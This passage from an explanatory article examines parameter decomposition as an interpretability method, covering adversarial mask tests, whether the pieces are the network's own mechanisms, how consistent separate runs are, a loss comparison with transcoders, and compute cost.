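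It is also unclear how much of the damage at 160 steps comes from tuning the masks to noise. Sharing masks across a batch weakens such attacks but doesn't eliminate them, and they get stronger as the number of pieces grows. Applying the masks found on one batch to a new batch would help settle this, because a systematic flaw would cause similar damage there and tuning to noise wouldn't.

The test may also be too strict when a real mechanism consists of several rank-one pieces that only make sense together, because the adversary can remove them separately. Grouping the pieces before training the masks would avoid this, but the current method groups them only afterwards.

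### The model's own mechanisms, or pieces fitted to the test

Parameter decomposition trains its pieces to pass ablation tests, so passing more such tests is limited evidence that the pieces are the network's own mechanisms. Christensen and Smith (2025) acknowledge in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that their evidence for faithfulness comes largely from ablations.

They also found that training can build a new, smaller circuit that the original network never had. They were decomposing GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. Most of the network's weights are irrelevant to two sentences, which leaves spare pieces that training can use to build such a circuit. To prevent this, they masked only a random subset of layers at a time, so that the masked layers had to work alongside unaltered ones. The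 2026 version does much the same with individual matrices.

Christensen and Smith then tested their pieces in the original network. Suppressing two directions linked to "Kobe Bryant" in the first MLP block made "basketball" much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. This is stronger evidence than a score under masks, because the rest of the network was intact and no spare pieces could take over the computation.

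Even in toy networks, different versions of parameter decomposition have found different parts. In a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the first version split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, while the random-mask version found a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier result was an error caused by a bad choice of the hyperparameter k, but they did not know beforehand which result was right.

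In the 67-million-parameter model, the number of pieces in use hardly depended on how many were available. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount, and in every case between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens. This suggests that training does not produce a specialised piece for each kind of text, because making more pieces available should then have led to more active ones.

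However, separate training runs don't find the same pieces. When the researchers matched each piece with its closest counterpart from a run with a different random starting point, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 would mean an identical direction and untrained pieces scored 0.01. They also compared groups of pieces, in case the runs had divided the same blocks differently, but the average rose only to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a piece found in one run belongs to one valid description of the network and isn't necessarily a uniquely real part of it.

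Predictable edits would be another useful kind of evidence. *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon case study, fine-tuned the same model through selected pieces. Performance improved once it switched to a single piece whose description mentioned only German. This is encouraging, but it is one informal experiment.

### Transcoders under matched objectives

The main alternative is a *transcoder*, a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP block using only a few active units at a time. With the usual training methods, parameter decomposition gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. But the comparison was uneven, because transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations, while parameter decomposition learns to match the model's final predictions.

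Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained transcoders on the final predictions too. They replaced all four MLP blocks in two ways, giving each transcoder either the original model's activations or activations that included errors from earlier transcoders. They also replaced one block at a time. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each imitate a single layer.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
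|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With matched objectives, parameter decomposition no longer has the lowest loss, but its results barely change between tests. Transcoders trained together learn to correct one another's errors, so they do badly when those errors are missing or different. The scores of fitted constants and pruned circuits can likewise depend partly on the exact conditions under which they were fitted. Parameter decomposition is stable partly because its training masks a different random subset of matrices at each step, which covers situations similar to all three tests.

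### Cost and scale

Decomposing this small model took a lot of compute. Based on the dimensions given in the paper, the importance network alone has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training the decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the original model. If compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, training the importance network took about twice as much compute as training the original model. The adversary's repeated runs required further compute.

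The announcement describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about, but no published result yet tests this on a large model. Llama-3.1-70B is about a thousand times the size of the model decomposed here. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need bigger importance networks and that deeper ones may need more adversarial steps.

Decomposing a model on only one kind of text might take much less compute. But narrow data leaves more of the weights unused, and Christensen and Smith saw training create new circuits under that condition.

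The method also depends on different inputs using different parts of the network. In a reply to a comment on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers said the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if they were all active at every position of every prompt. It can still isolate some constantly active behaviour. In the small model, one pair of pieces accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens, and both pieces are important at more than 96 per cent of positions.
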